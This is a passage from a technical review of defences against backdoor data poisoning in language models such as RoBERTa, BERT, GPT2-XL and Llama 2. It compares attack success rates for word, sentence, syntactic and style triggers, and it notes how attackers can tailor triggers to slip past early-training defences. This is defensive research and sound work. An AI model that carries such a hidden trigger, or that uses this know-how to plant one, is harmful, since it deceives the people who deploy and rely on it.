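Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiments on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model similar in design to BERT. They used SST-2, AG News (news items labelled by topic) and HSOL (for detecting hate speech and offensive language). The main triggers were inserted words and syntactic rewrites.

The clearest success was on SST-2 with inserted words as the trigger. Reducing the bottleneck in the original adapter design from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%. Hardly any of the backdoor can have been left, because the ASR for the same type of trigger was still 12.28% when Cui and colleagues removed every poisoned sentence before training BERT. Clean accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%, or about 15 more mistakes on 1,821 test sentences.

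As the bottleneck narrowed, LoRA and prefix-tuning showed the same pattern. Without the small generating network, LoRA and Adapter did not protect the model well under normal settings, so training few weights was not enough by itself.

The researchers also tracked LoRA's clean accuracy and ASR during training on SST-2. With a bottleneck of 256, both ended up high, but clean accuracy rose first. With a bottleneck of 1, clean accuracy rose after a slow start and the ASR stayed low. They also plotted the model's internal representations of test sentences in two dimensions. Early in training with the wide bottleneck, negative reviews containing a trigger almost overlapped with ordinary negative reviews. By the end, the triggered reviews had separated into four clusters, one for each of the trigger words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq".

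The plot for the narrow bottleneck late in training looked much like the plot for the wide one early in training. This fits the two-stage hypothesis, but it could also happen if the narrow bottleneck only slowed training down.

Increasing the poisoning ratio had little effect when the triggers were inserted words, but a large effect when they were syntactic rewrites. The table gives results on SST-2 for LoRA with a bottleneck of 1, trained for ten epochs.

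| Poisoning ratio | Clean accuracy, words | ASR, words | Clean accuracy, syntactic | ASR, syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 92.53% | 10.20% | – | – |
| 5% | 92.64% | 10.96% | – | – |
| 7.5% | 92.42% | 11.51% | – | – |
| 10% | 92.48% | 11.62% | 91.98% | 42.11% |
| 12.5% | 90.66% | 14.47% | 91.93% | 48.36% |
| 15% | – | – | 91.82% | 53.84% |
| 17.5% | – | – | 91.60% | 61.62% |
| 20% | – | – | 91.65% | 65.90% |

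Five times as much poison raised the ASR by only about four points with inserted words, but doubling the poison raised the ASR by almost 24 points with syntactic rewrites. Clean accuracy hardly changed with the rewrites, so the owner would have had no sign that the defence was failing.

### Syntactic, sentence and style triggers

Some of the 42.11% for syntactic rewrites is ordinary error. In Cui and colleagues' tests without any poisoned sentences, the background rate was 32.46% for syntactic rewrites, 29.02% for the Bible style and 15.35% for an inserted sentence. Subtracting the syntactic background rate from Zhu and colleagues' results attributes about 10 points of the syntactic ASR to the backdoor at a poisoning ratio of 10%, and about 33 points at 20%. These estimates are rough, because the two studies used different models and may have used different test sentences.

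Shorter training and lower learning rates also reduced the syntactic ASR in most cases, but not by much on AG News. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewrites change news items so heavily that the trigger becomes easy to learn. Dataset size may also matter. In Cui and colleagues' version, AG News has 108,000 training examples, nearly 16 times as many as SST-2, so a single epoch involves far more updates. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the same restrictions worked against inserted words on AG News.

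Zhu and colleagues also tested an inserted sentence and the Bible style on SST-2. The bottleneck results below are for LoRA, and the others are for full fine-tuning.

| Setting | Clean accuracy, sentence | ASR, sentence | Clean accuracy, style | ASR, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck 32 | 94.56% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 85.96% |
| Bottleneck 4 | 93.96% | 98.36% | 94.01% | 61.51% |
| Bottleneck 2 | 92.37% | 65.13% | 92.59% | 58.77% |
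| Bottleneck 1 | 92.81% | 42.21% | 91.43% | 60.86% |
| 10 epochs | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 2 epochs | 93.03% | 86.95% | 94.01% | 72.15% |
| 1 epoch | 90.77% | 35.20% | 93.79% | 61.84% |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 94.08% | 93.30% | 61.18% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

A bottleneck of 4 barely affected the sentence trigger, although the same width had almost eliminated the word trigger in the original adapter design. Even the strictest settings left much of the sentence backdoor in place. The lowest attack success rate, 35.20%, was still about 20 points above Cui and colleagues' background rate, and clean accuracy fell by about four points at that setting.

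No single method was best for both triggers. Training for one epoch gave the lowest ASR for the sentence trigger, and the lowest learning rate did so for the style trigger. Narrowing the bottleneck from 2 to 1 helped against the sentence trigger but not the style trigger. Even when varying the number of epochs, Zhu and colleagues didn't use the same settings for both triggers, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the sentence trigger and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the style trigger.

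In a small image experiment, restricted training gave some protection against a patch but none against a blended pattern, which supports their suspicion that global triggers are easier to learn than local ones. An inserted sentence fits this explanation less well, because it leaves the rest of the review unchanged. But it gives the model several words to recognise instead of one, which may be enough to speed up learning.

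### A rare task in place of a trigger

If the model learns triggers late because they are rare, it should learn any other rare pattern late, even a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues tested this by mixing all 6,920 SST-2 training sentences with 464 news items from AG News, which made up about 6% of the mixture. They trained RoBERTa on this mixture under each kind of restriction and tested it on both tasks.

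| Setting | Performance on film reviews | Performance on news |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, bottleneck 32 | 94.56% | 95.42% |
| LoRA, bottleneck 6 | 93.47% | 89.82% |
| LoRA, bottleneck 1 | 92.20% | 71.21% |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 94.95% | 92.79% |
| Full fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 93.68% | 83.92% |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.23% | 93.05% |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.41% | 78.82% |
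| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.93% | 69.13% |

All three restrictions hurt the rare task much more than the common one. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered performance by about 24 points on news and about 2 on film reviews. The experiment used no trigger or deliberately wrong labels, so this is good evidence that restricted training favours common patterns in general.

The news result is weaker evidence about triggers because sorting news by topic requires a model to use many different words, whereas the "cf" rule requires only one. A trigger as rare as the news items could still be much quicker to learn. The effect is also gradual, and the most restricted models still classified about 70% of the news items correctly.

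The experiment also shows that restricted training can make a model worse at rare but legitimate kinds of example, because it doesn't distinguish them from rare triggers. The clean accuracy on SST-2 doesn't show this problem. If a spam filter's training data contained only a few hundred messages in Welsh, the defence might leave the filter much worse at classifying Welsh messages. A fall of 24 points on 6% of the inputs lowers overall accuracy by only about 1.5 points, so an owner who checked only the average could easily miss it.

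### The comparison with other defences

Zhu and colleagues compared their methods with four others on SST-2. ONION deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to a language model. BKI looks for words with an unusually strong influence on a trained model and discards the training examples that contain them. STRIP and RAP alter a sentence and flag it if the model's prediction is unusually stable. ONION, STRIP and RAP normally screen inputs at test time, so the researchers adapted them to clean the training data.

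The table gives attack success rates (ASRs). The "as reported" column gives the researchers' figures for their own defence, and the next column gives their results for LoRA with the bottleneck fixed at 1.

| Trigger | As reported | LoRA, bottleneck 1 | ONION | BKI | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 7.89% | 11.62% | 10.20% | 76.75% | 99.12% | 82.89% |
| Syntactic rewrite | 42.11% | 42.11% | 86.29% | 93.09% | 89.47% | 91.67% |
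| Inserted sentence | 42.21% | 42.21% | 99.89% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 87.61% |
| Bible style | 42.21% | 60.86% | 81.58% | 80.48% | 85.09% | 85.53% |

The reported results come from different defences. The syntactic and sentence trigger results match LoRA with a bottleneck of 1, while the style result matches full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The word result comes from a third setting, with a clean accuracy of 94.23%. A defender could choose a setting for each trigger this way only by knowing which attack to expect or by measuring the ASR with the attacker's trigger.

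With a bottleneck of 1 for every attack, the defence still beats all four other defences on three of the triggers. On the style trigger, its lead over the best of them shrinks from about 38 points to about 20. On inserted words, it falls behind ONION by about 13 of the roughly 900 negative test reviews. Zhu and colleagues did not report how much their results vary between training runs, so a gap that small is weak evidence that ONION is better. A fall from 97% to 8% is far too large for variation between runs to matter.

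The defences used for comparison were also not the strongest available for these triggers. ONION and BKI look for suspicious words, so they are unlikely to catch a rewritten sentence that contains none. Cui and colleagues had developed another defence, CUBE, that does not depend on particular words. It trains a model on the poisoned data, groups the training sentences by their internal representations, keeps only the largest group for each label and trains again on those. With BERT at a poisoning ratio of 10%, CUBE's ASRs were 15.90% for words, 45.61% for syntactic rewrites, 24.01% for a sentence and 22.43% for style. CUBE looks better than restricted training against the sentence and style triggers, and about the same against the syntactic one.

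The two sets of results are hard to compare directly, though. For BKI on inserted words, Cui and colleagues measured an ASR of 15.79%, while Zhu and colleagues measured 76.75%. For STRIP on the sentence trigger, they measured 28.62% and 100% respectively. Because the results differ so much on the same dataset, a ranking from either experiment is only tentative. *Setting the Trap* (2023) later compared its own defence with restricted training on SST-2 and RoBERTa-base. Its defence kept the ASR below 30% for all four trigger types it tested.

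### Choosing a setting without knowing the attack

In practice, the defender can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate (ASR), and clean accuracy is a poor indicator of the ASR. Against the sentence trigger, a bottleneck of 1 gave higher clean accuracy and a lower ASR than a bottleneck of 2. Against syntactic rewrites, clean accuracy stayed near 92% as more poisoned data raised the ASR from 42% to 66%.

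A defender could plant a practice trigger in the training data and measure its attack success rate (ASR), but the result would apply only to that trigger. A test with inserted words might suggest that a bottleneck of 4 is safe, yet a real attacker who used a sentence as the trigger could still succeed almost every time. Wu and colleagues similarly object that reducing capacity requires careful tuning for each attack and still works poorly against syntactic triggers.

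Always using the strictest setting would make the model less accurate on clean data. In the sentence experiment, reducing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 raised the error rate on clean reviews from 5.44% to 7.19%, about a third more mistakes. A defender whose dataset was never poisoned would lose a similar amount of accuracy for no benefit. That may be acceptable for a spam filter trained on anonymous uploads, but it is harder to justify when the data comes from a trusted source.

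## Does a network learn the trigger before or after the real task?

Early stopping and tight bottlenecks can keep a trigger out only if the network learns it after the real task. Other defences, developed mostly for images, rely on the network learning poisoned examples within the first few epochs, so that a defender can identify them by how quickly their error falls. Experiments support both possibilities, and the order seems to depend on conditions that the defender only partly controls.

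### Poisoned images learned in two epochs

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack, and trained a small image network from scratch on each. The triggers included patches, blended patterns, faint stripes and patterns that differed from image to image. They tracked the training loss separately for clean and poisoned images. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero on poisoned images after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster when the attack was stronger or a larger share of the images was poisoned.

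Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily stop a network from learning the trigger first, because if it learns the trigger slowly, they have to accept a lower attack success rate or poison more of the data. *DLP* (2024) found the same order with the same network and dataset, for a patch and for stripes added without changing any labels. Early in training, the network was more accurate on the poisoned images than on the clean ones.

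### Isolating the fast examples and unlearning them

A defender might hope to delete the examples with the lowest loss and carry on training. This works badly because the network soon learns many clean images too. After 20 epochs with a patch trigger, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore changes the training to keep the two groups apart. In the early epochs it minimises

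sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

for each image, where ℓ is the loss and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Above the threshold, training reduces the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, so clean images tend to hover around that level. Poisoned images escape below it because their loss falls so quickly. With the threshold in place, all 500 of the isolated images were poisoned.

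The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the threshold.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally for 60 epochs on the whole dataset, poison included, to recover clean accuracy.
4. Train for 20 more epochs at a very low learning rate, now raising the loss on the isolated images.

The last step works against the whole backdoor because all the poisoned images share a trigger rule and a target label. Breaking the link between trigger and label for 500 of them also weakens it for the roughly 4,500 that the defender never found. Deleting the 500 instead and retraining from scratch left the patch's attack success rate at 100%.

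The table gives the main results on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning ratio of 10%.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 3.04% | 85.43% | 86.11% |
| Stripes | 99.46% | 0.09% | 84.16% | 88.27% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 16.23% | 84.51% | 84.06% |
| Different pattern for each image | 100% | 18.46% | 83.88% | 85.34% |
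| Average of ten attacks | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% |

These are large reductions with almost no loss of clean accuracy compared with an undefended network, although a network trained on clean data reached 89.12%. The defence also lowered the ASR when there were far more poisoned images than it isolated. When half the images were poisoned, it cut the ASR to 4.98% for the patch and 27.28% for the blended pattern. When 70% were poisoned, the blended pattern's ASR was still 62.28%.

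The network learned the blended pattern very quickly, but the defence still removed it less completely than the patch. Li and colleagues suspect that clean images contain similar patterns, which makes the poisoned ones harder to isolate and unlearn. This defence requires the network to learn the trigger quickly, but fast learning may not be enough.

Later researchers kept the premise and refined the isolation step. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three such defences from 2023 to 2025, including one that isolates examples gradually to catch fewer clean ones by mistake. Defences that use a trigger-only model, a weak companion trained to absorb the trigger, rely on much the same premise.

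### Why a trigger might be easy to learn

Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the frequency of the function that the network learns, meaning how sharply the output changes as the input changes. A low-frequency function gives similar outputs for similar inputs, while a high-frequency function can change its answer after a tiny edit. Sentiment has some of this sharpness, since adding "not" can turn praise into a complaint. The rule for triggered reviews has none, because every review containing "cf" gets the same answer.

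Researchers trained BERT on SST-2 with either inserted words or an inserted sentence as the trigger. They used a filter to split the model's outputs into a smooth, low-frequency part and a rapidly varying, high-frequency part, then divided the size of each part by the size of the whole output. For triggered reviews, the low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training. The high-frequency ratio was typically about a hundred times smaller than for clean reviews, where it grew during training. Earlier research found that neural networks tend to fit low frequencies first, which would explain why the trigger rule is quick to learn. The low-frequency error on triggered reviews did drop much faster than the error on clean ones, after fluctuating at first.

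I would expect part of this result from the way the comparison is set up, whatever the network does.

The correct answer for every triggered review is "positive", and a constant function has no high-frequency part. Clean reviews have two possible answers, so a fairer comparison would set triggered reviews against clean reviews of one class. The measurement also leaves out the hardest part of the trigger rule, which is that adding "cf" to a negative review must flip the answer.

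Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, give more direct evidence that trigger rules are simple. For each image, they searched for the smallest part that was enough to produce the network's output. On clean images that part was large and covered the main object, but on poisoned images it was small, even when the trigger covered the whole picture. They then cut eight of these full-image triggers down to about 40% of the image, restored the original pixels elsewhere and trained new networks on the result. The full triggers still worked at test time with little or no loss of ASR, and three worked slightly better.

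This shows that a network needs only part of a large trigger, but not when it learns that part. It also suggests that a global trigger might be easy to learn because the network can learn whichever part is easiest.

### Experiments in which the real task came first

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) reported the opposite order three years before Anti-Backdoor Learning. In several settings with corrupted data, including a CIFAR-10 backdoor with 250 poisoned images, networks were more accurate on the good examples early in training. Their defence drops the examples with the highest early loss and retrains on the rest. Anti-Backdoor Learning treats the examples with the lowest loss as suspect, so at least one of the two defences will select the wrong examples on any given dataset.

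Li and colleagues reply that the earlier work covered only simple patch attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that networks learn a patch trigger quickly. The number of poisoned images is a more likely cause, since they used about 5,000 in their main experiments.

Zhu and colleagues found that networks can learn the trigger after the real task in images as well as in text. They took VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, clean accuracy was high and the ASR of a patch trigger was low for the first few epochs. Stopping after five epochs at that rate gave a much lower ASR than training for 50 epochs at 1 × 10⁻², with some loss of clean accuracy. Neither a lower learning rate nor fewer epochs helped against a blended pattern.

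They attribute the disagreement with Li and colleagues to pretraining and the learning rate. A network that can already extract the features of ordinary images has less to learn for the real task. The comparison can't separate the two causes, because *Anti-Backdoor Learning* used a different network and a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is 200 times higher. The blended result also shows that pretraining and a low learning rate together do not guarantee that a network learns the trigger late.

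### How one model can learn in either order

A small calculation shows how pretraining, the poisoning ratio and the strength of the trigger could each change the order. Suppose a classifier gives each review the score

w₁s + w₂c

and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The feature s is +1 for positive wording and −1 for negative wording, and stands for what a pretrained model can already recognise. The feature c is 1 if the review contains "cf" and 0 otherwise. A tenth of the reviews are poisoned, and training starts with both weights at zero and uses the logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes.

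At a learning rate of 1, the first step over the whole dataset raises w₁ by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 and w₂ by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The classifier now gets every clean review right. A triggered negative review has a score of w₂ − w₁, which stays below zero for about 40 steps, until w₂ overtakes w₁ and the attack success rate (ASR) jumps from 0 to 100%. The classifier therefore learns the trigger after the real task, and stopping training before the jump would keep the ASR at 0 with every clean review still classified correctly.

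Without pretraining, the classifier does not start with s and must learn the task from single words. Suppose "dull" occurs in 2% of the reviews and 90% of those are labelled negative. The first step changes its weight by 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.008, about a sixth of the change for "cf", so the classifier learns the trigger first. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, the change for "cf" is only 0.005, so the classifier learns "dull" first.

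A stronger trigger can outweigh even the ready-made feature. If the trigger sets c to 3 instead of 1, the first step raises w₂ by 0.15 and the trigger adds 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 to the score. This exceeds the 0.4 for negative wording, so the backdoor works after a single step. A blended pattern that changes every pixel may resemble this stronger trigger, and a small patch may resemble the weaker one. Real networks are far more complicated, so the example shows only that the same learning process can produce either order.

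### Which conditions explain the disagreement?

*BackdoorBench* (2024) varied the poisoning ratio and trigger strength on CIFAR-10, using three triggers: a patch, a blended pattern and stripes. In most cases the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and a higher poisoning ratio or a stronger trigger widened the difference. With the patch, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss, although the backdoor still reached a high attack success rate.

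Measurements with the blended pattern suggest why the poisoning ratio matters. Poisoned images all push the network towards the same label, so their updates are more similar to one another than those of clean images, and each update is larger. But when only 0.1% of the data (50 images) is poisoned, there are too few of these updates to dominate training.

*BackdoorBench* suggests that the network learned the patch slowly because of data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters training images and can move a small patch or cut it off. Li and colleagues deliberately left augmentation out of the early stage of their defence, so this could account for some of the disagreement. It remains a conjecture until someone repeats the patch experiment with and without augmentation.

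*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) compared seven triggers on CIFAR-10 and found that networks learned some faster than clean images and others more slowly. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six attacks by estimating how much information about the input the network's last hidden layer carried. In its main example, a patch trigger with a poisoning ratio of 10%, the network took in the poisoned images rapidly at the start of training. Later in training, the pattern differed between attacks.

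| Experiment | Network | Trigger | Measure | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Image network, not pretrained | Nine types | Training loss | Trigger |
| Shen and Sanghavi | Image network | 250 marked images | Accuracy on training images | Real task |
| Wu and colleagues | Pretrained BERT | Words or a sentence | Error in the outputs | Trigger |
| Zhu and colleagues, text | Pretrained RoBERTa with LoRA | Words | ASR | Real task |
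| Zhu and colleagues, images | Pretrained VGG16, low learning rate | Patch | ASR | Real task |
| *BackdoorBench* | Image network | Patch, blend or stripes | Training loss | Usually the trigger |
| Alex and colleagues | Image network | Seven types | Training loss | Depends on the trigger |

Pretraining alone does not explain the pattern, because the two text experiments both used pretrained models, the same dataset and the same trigger words. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, also found that BERT-based models learn simple cues early. When trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the models quickly came to rely on negations, numbers and other words that happened to occur with a particular label. Unlike triggers, however, these words are common in the data. The researchers also froze BERT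 for the first epoch, so the early learning took place only in the layers added on top.

The role of the learning rate is less clear. In the small example, halving the rate would roughly double the number of steps in each phase without changing their order. A low rate might therefore only make it easier to see a short delay in learning the trigger. One epoch of CIFAR-10 usually involves hundreds of updates, so a researcher who measures the ASR once per epoch could miss a gap of 40 steps. A high rate might also damage the pretrained features, removing the real task's advantage. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train the same network with and without pretraining at several learning rates, and measure it many times within the first epoch.

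Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Average loss on clean data stays high until the network has learned the difficult examples, but clean accuracy can be good long before that. A network might learn the easy clean examples, then the trigger, then the difficult clean examples. Someone comparing clean accuracy with the attack success rate would then conclude that the trigger came late, but would conclude that it came early if they compared average losses. The error curve that Wu and colleagues measured for triggered reviews, which fluctuated before dropping quickly, would fit this sequence, but nobody has shown that the sequence explains the difference between the two text experiments.

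Poisoned examples can also have lower loss before the network has learned any trigger. If an attacker relabels a tenth of every CIFAR-10 class as the target class, that class grows from 10% of the data to 19%. A network that had learned only how common each class is would have a loss of 1.66 on the poisoned images and 2.41 on clean images from other classes. This difference is too small to explain a loss near zero after two epochs, but it could affect a comparison made very early in training.

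### Choosing a defence when the order is unknown

Early stopping lowers clean accuracy somewhat without removing the backdoor if the network learns the trigger early, as happened with the blended pattern on VGG16. If the network learns the trigger late, the examples with the lowest early loss are mostly easy clean ones, so Anti-Backdoor Learning would unlearn those and leave the backdoor in place.

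A defender can influence whether the network learns the trigger or the real task first through pretraining, augmentation and perhaps the learning rate. Early stopping is most likely to work with a pretrained model and a low learning rate, while isolation probably works best without augmentation. But the attacker chooses the trigger and the poisoning ratio, and can tailor both to the defence. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) warns that an attack designed to make the network learn the poison slowly can get past defences that rely on differences early in training.

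BaDLoss, a defence by Alex and colleagues, allows for either order. It records the loss of every training example over 30 epochs and compares each curve with those of 250 examples known to be clean. It then discards the 40% of examples with the most unusual curves, whether the loss falls quickly or slowly, and trains a new model on the rest. When several attacks were present at once on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 7.98% with BaDLoss and 64.48% with the other defences tested, which included Anti-Backdoor Learning.

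Discarding 40% of the CIFAR-10 images removed at least a third of the clean ones, because only about 8% of the images were poisoned. Overall clean accuracy fell only slightly, but rare and difficult examples also tend to have unusual loss curves, so the average could hide a larger drop in accuracy on them, as it can with restricted training.

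## When do small adapters fail to keep the trigger out?

Many developers already train small adapters, so any protection these give against backdoors would require no extra work. LoRA usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but often leaves it high enough to satisfy an attacker, so two studies of ordinary adapters that seem to disagree can both be right. Wu and colleagues found that most backdoors still worked, while Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does.

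### Three adapters against four triggers

Wu and colleagues trained BERT with LoRA, the original adapter design and prefix-tuning, without the small generating network that Zhu and colleagues had added. They used a bottleneck of 8, ten epochs and a poisoning ratio of 10% for every attack. The datasets were SST-2, HSOL, 20,000 items from AG News, and Lingspam, a collection of emails averaging about 695 words. The table gives ASRs for two of the four datasets.

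| Dataset and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapter | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted words | 94.63% | 65.57% | 55.26% | 86.73% |
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 99.89% | 96.16% | 87.83% | 99.89% |
| SST-2, syntactic rewrite | 93.53% | 52.96% | 45.39% | 68.64% |
| SST-2, Bible style | 77.19% | 57.24% | 60.96% | 63.60% |
| AG News, inserted words | 51.25% | 3.28% | 2.56% | 50.37% |
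| AG News, inserted sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News, syntactic rewrite | 99.47% | 98.16% | 93.75% | 98.75% |
| AG News, Bible style | 87.59% | 77.76% | 50.18% | 78.69% |

Across the four datasets, LoRA had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in 15 of the 16 combinations of trigger and dataset, and tied with it for the sentence trigger on AG News. But the only trigger in the table that LoRA kept out was inserted words on AG News, which worked only half the time even without a defence. The adapters also lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by one to five points.

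The adapters seemed to do much better on Lingspam, where LoRA cut the sentence trigger's ASR from 86.11% to 1.24%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 99.65% to 90.34%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had not finished learning its real task. Lingspam also had the fewest training updates, which supports this explanation. Ten passes in batches of 32 come to about 810 updates on Lingspam, 1,820 on HSOL, 2,160 on SST-2 and 6,250 on AG News. LoRA's ASR for the sentence trigger rises in the same order: 1.24%, 93.16%, 96.16% and 100%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a small adapter mainly delays learning of the trigger.

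### How MuScleLoRA changes the training

Wu and colleagues concluded that low rank alone was not enough to keep the trigger out. Their defence, Multi-Scale Low-Rank Adaptation (MuScleLoRA), keeps the small adapter and changes the training in two ways.

The first follows from their Fourier measurements, which suggested that the trigger rule is smoother than the real task and therefore quicker to learn. MuScleLoRA tries to make the real task look smoother. In one LoRA module near the end of the network, it multiplies the reduced input by a list of fixed factors S before expanding it again:

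Wx + B(S ⊙ Ax)

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in Ax is multiplied by its own factor. For the smaller BERT model, the eight factors run from 1 to 28. The idea is that a function that changes rapidly in x changes more slowly in a stretched version of x. For instance, setting z = 20x turns sin(20x) into sin(z), which a network can fit more easily.

The factors add no capacity, because after training a developer can multiply them into A and get an ordinary LoRA update of the same rank. Like Zhu and colleagues' bottleneck, the scaling can therefore only work by changing how training proceeds.

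The second change requires a few dozen examples that the defender knows to be clean. Wu and colleagues used 96 for BERT and 128 for larger models, and suggest that a defender could label them by hand. At each step, the defender computes the gradient g on a batch of the untrusted data and the gradient g_c on a batch of clean examples. The method then replaces g with an aligned gradient:

g_a = (|g · g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

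This has the length of g's projection onto g_c, but it always points in the clean direction, even when the untrusted batch pulls the opposite way. Following so few examples could leave the model badly trained, so the method mixes some of the original gradient back in:

ĝ = (1 − μ)g_a + μg

Suppose the clean examples give g_c = (1, 0) and a heavily poisoned batch gives g = (−0.6, 0.8). The aligned gradient is (0.6, 0). With μ = 0.1, the update uses (0.48, 0.08), which reduces the second component, zero in g_c, from 0.8 to 0.08.

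For BERT, μ rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. For the larger models it stays at 0, so the clean examples alone set the direction of every update and the downloaded dataset affects only the update's size. The low ASRs on those models are therefore less surprising, and they should be compared with results from a model trained on only the 128 clean examples, which was not among the defences tested.

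### Which part does the work?

Wu and colleagues removed the parts of MuScleLoRA in turn and repeated the attacks on BERT. The table shows their results averaged over the four triggers.

| Training | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, ASR | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.3% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 84.6% |
| Low rank only | 88.9% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
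| Alignment only | 90.8% | 86.8% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| Low rank and scaling | 87.4% | 52.4% | 89.5% | 68.0% |
| Low rank and alignment | 82.1% | 32.4% | 85.0% | 4.4% |
| All three | 87.2% | 22.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |

Alignment accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR), but only when combined with low rank. With the sentence trigger on AG News, the ASR was 99.94% with low rank and scaling, and adding alignment cut it to 3.90%.

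Alignment may do so little in full fine-tuning because clean examples produce no gradient for some weights. For instance, clean reviews that never contain "cf" produce no gradient for BERT's embedding of it. Even a tenth of the original gradient could then steadily change that embedding, whereas LoRA freezes it. This explanation fits the method's design, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Low rank with alignment made the model much less accurate, and scaling recovered about five points of accuracy on SST-2 and two on AG News. Scaling also lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 but raised it slightly on AG News, where the ASR for syntactic rewrites rose from 8.18% to 17.02%.

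MuScleLoRA's abstract says that it reduces average ASRs to below 15%, but those are averages across datasets. On SST-2 the average is 22.6%, though little of that may be due to the backdoor. The individual ASRs were 12.94% for word triggers, 18.97% for a sentence trigger, 25.11% for syntactic rewrites and 33.22% for the Bible style. Each is below Cui and colleagues' background rate or at most about four percentage points above it, a rough sign that MuScleLoRA removed most of each backdoor.

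Clean accuracy fell substantially. The error rate rose from 8.7% to 12.8% on SST-2, an increase of almost half, and by about 70% on AG News. For the style trigger on SST-2, the clustering defence CUBE had a lower ASR (22.43%) than MuScleLoRA and kept clean accuracy at 90.83%.

MuScleLoRA uses the same settings for every attack on a given model, which answers part of the objection to Zhu and colleagues' method, but someone still has to choose those settings. The larger version of BERT learned the trigger when the learning rate was high and only partly learned the real task when it was low. The best scaling factors also depend on the model, and finding them takes trial runs. The source of the clean examples mattered less. When the researchers took them from IMDB, a collection of much longer film reviews, the ASR barely changed on the smaller BERT model. On the larger one, it rose from 17.54%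 to 30.15% for syntactic rewrites.

The method also assumes that the poison is in the dataset. If the backdoor is already in the pretrained weights, the adapter has to make the model forget it, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that LoRA does this poorly.

### Larger language models

Wu and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiments on two models that are now old, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). They added a small classification layer to each and trained for five epochs, using a bottleneck of 2 for the ordinary adapters.

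| Model and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, LoRA | ASR, MuScleLoRA | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, words | 81.91% | 66.56% | 17.98% | 94.45% | 90.94% |
| GPT2-XL, sentence | 100% | 96.82% | 9.32% | 94.45% | 91.10% |
| GPT2-XL, syntactic | 93.42% | 66.02% | 18.42% | 93.57% | 90.17% |
| GPT2-XL, style | 99.67% | 88.82% | 34.10% | 94.23% | 90.94% |
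| Llama 2, words | 98.13% | 16.56% | 10.64% | 95.39% | 94.62% |
| Llama 2, sentence | 100% | 93.53% | 13.92% | 94.72% | 94.07% |
| Llama 2, syntactic | 96.05% | 78.07% | 26.86% | 96.05% | 94.62% |
| Llama 2, style | 98.58% | 93.86% | 39.03% | 96.43% | 94.73% |

Plain LoRA protected Llama 2 fairly well against inserted words but hardly at all against the style trigger. Its result for the sentence trigger is hard to interpret because clean accuracy in that run was only 59.39%, and a model that classified nearly everything as positive would also have a very high ASR. MuScleLoRA did far better on both models, and on Llama 2 it reduced clean accuracy by less than two points.

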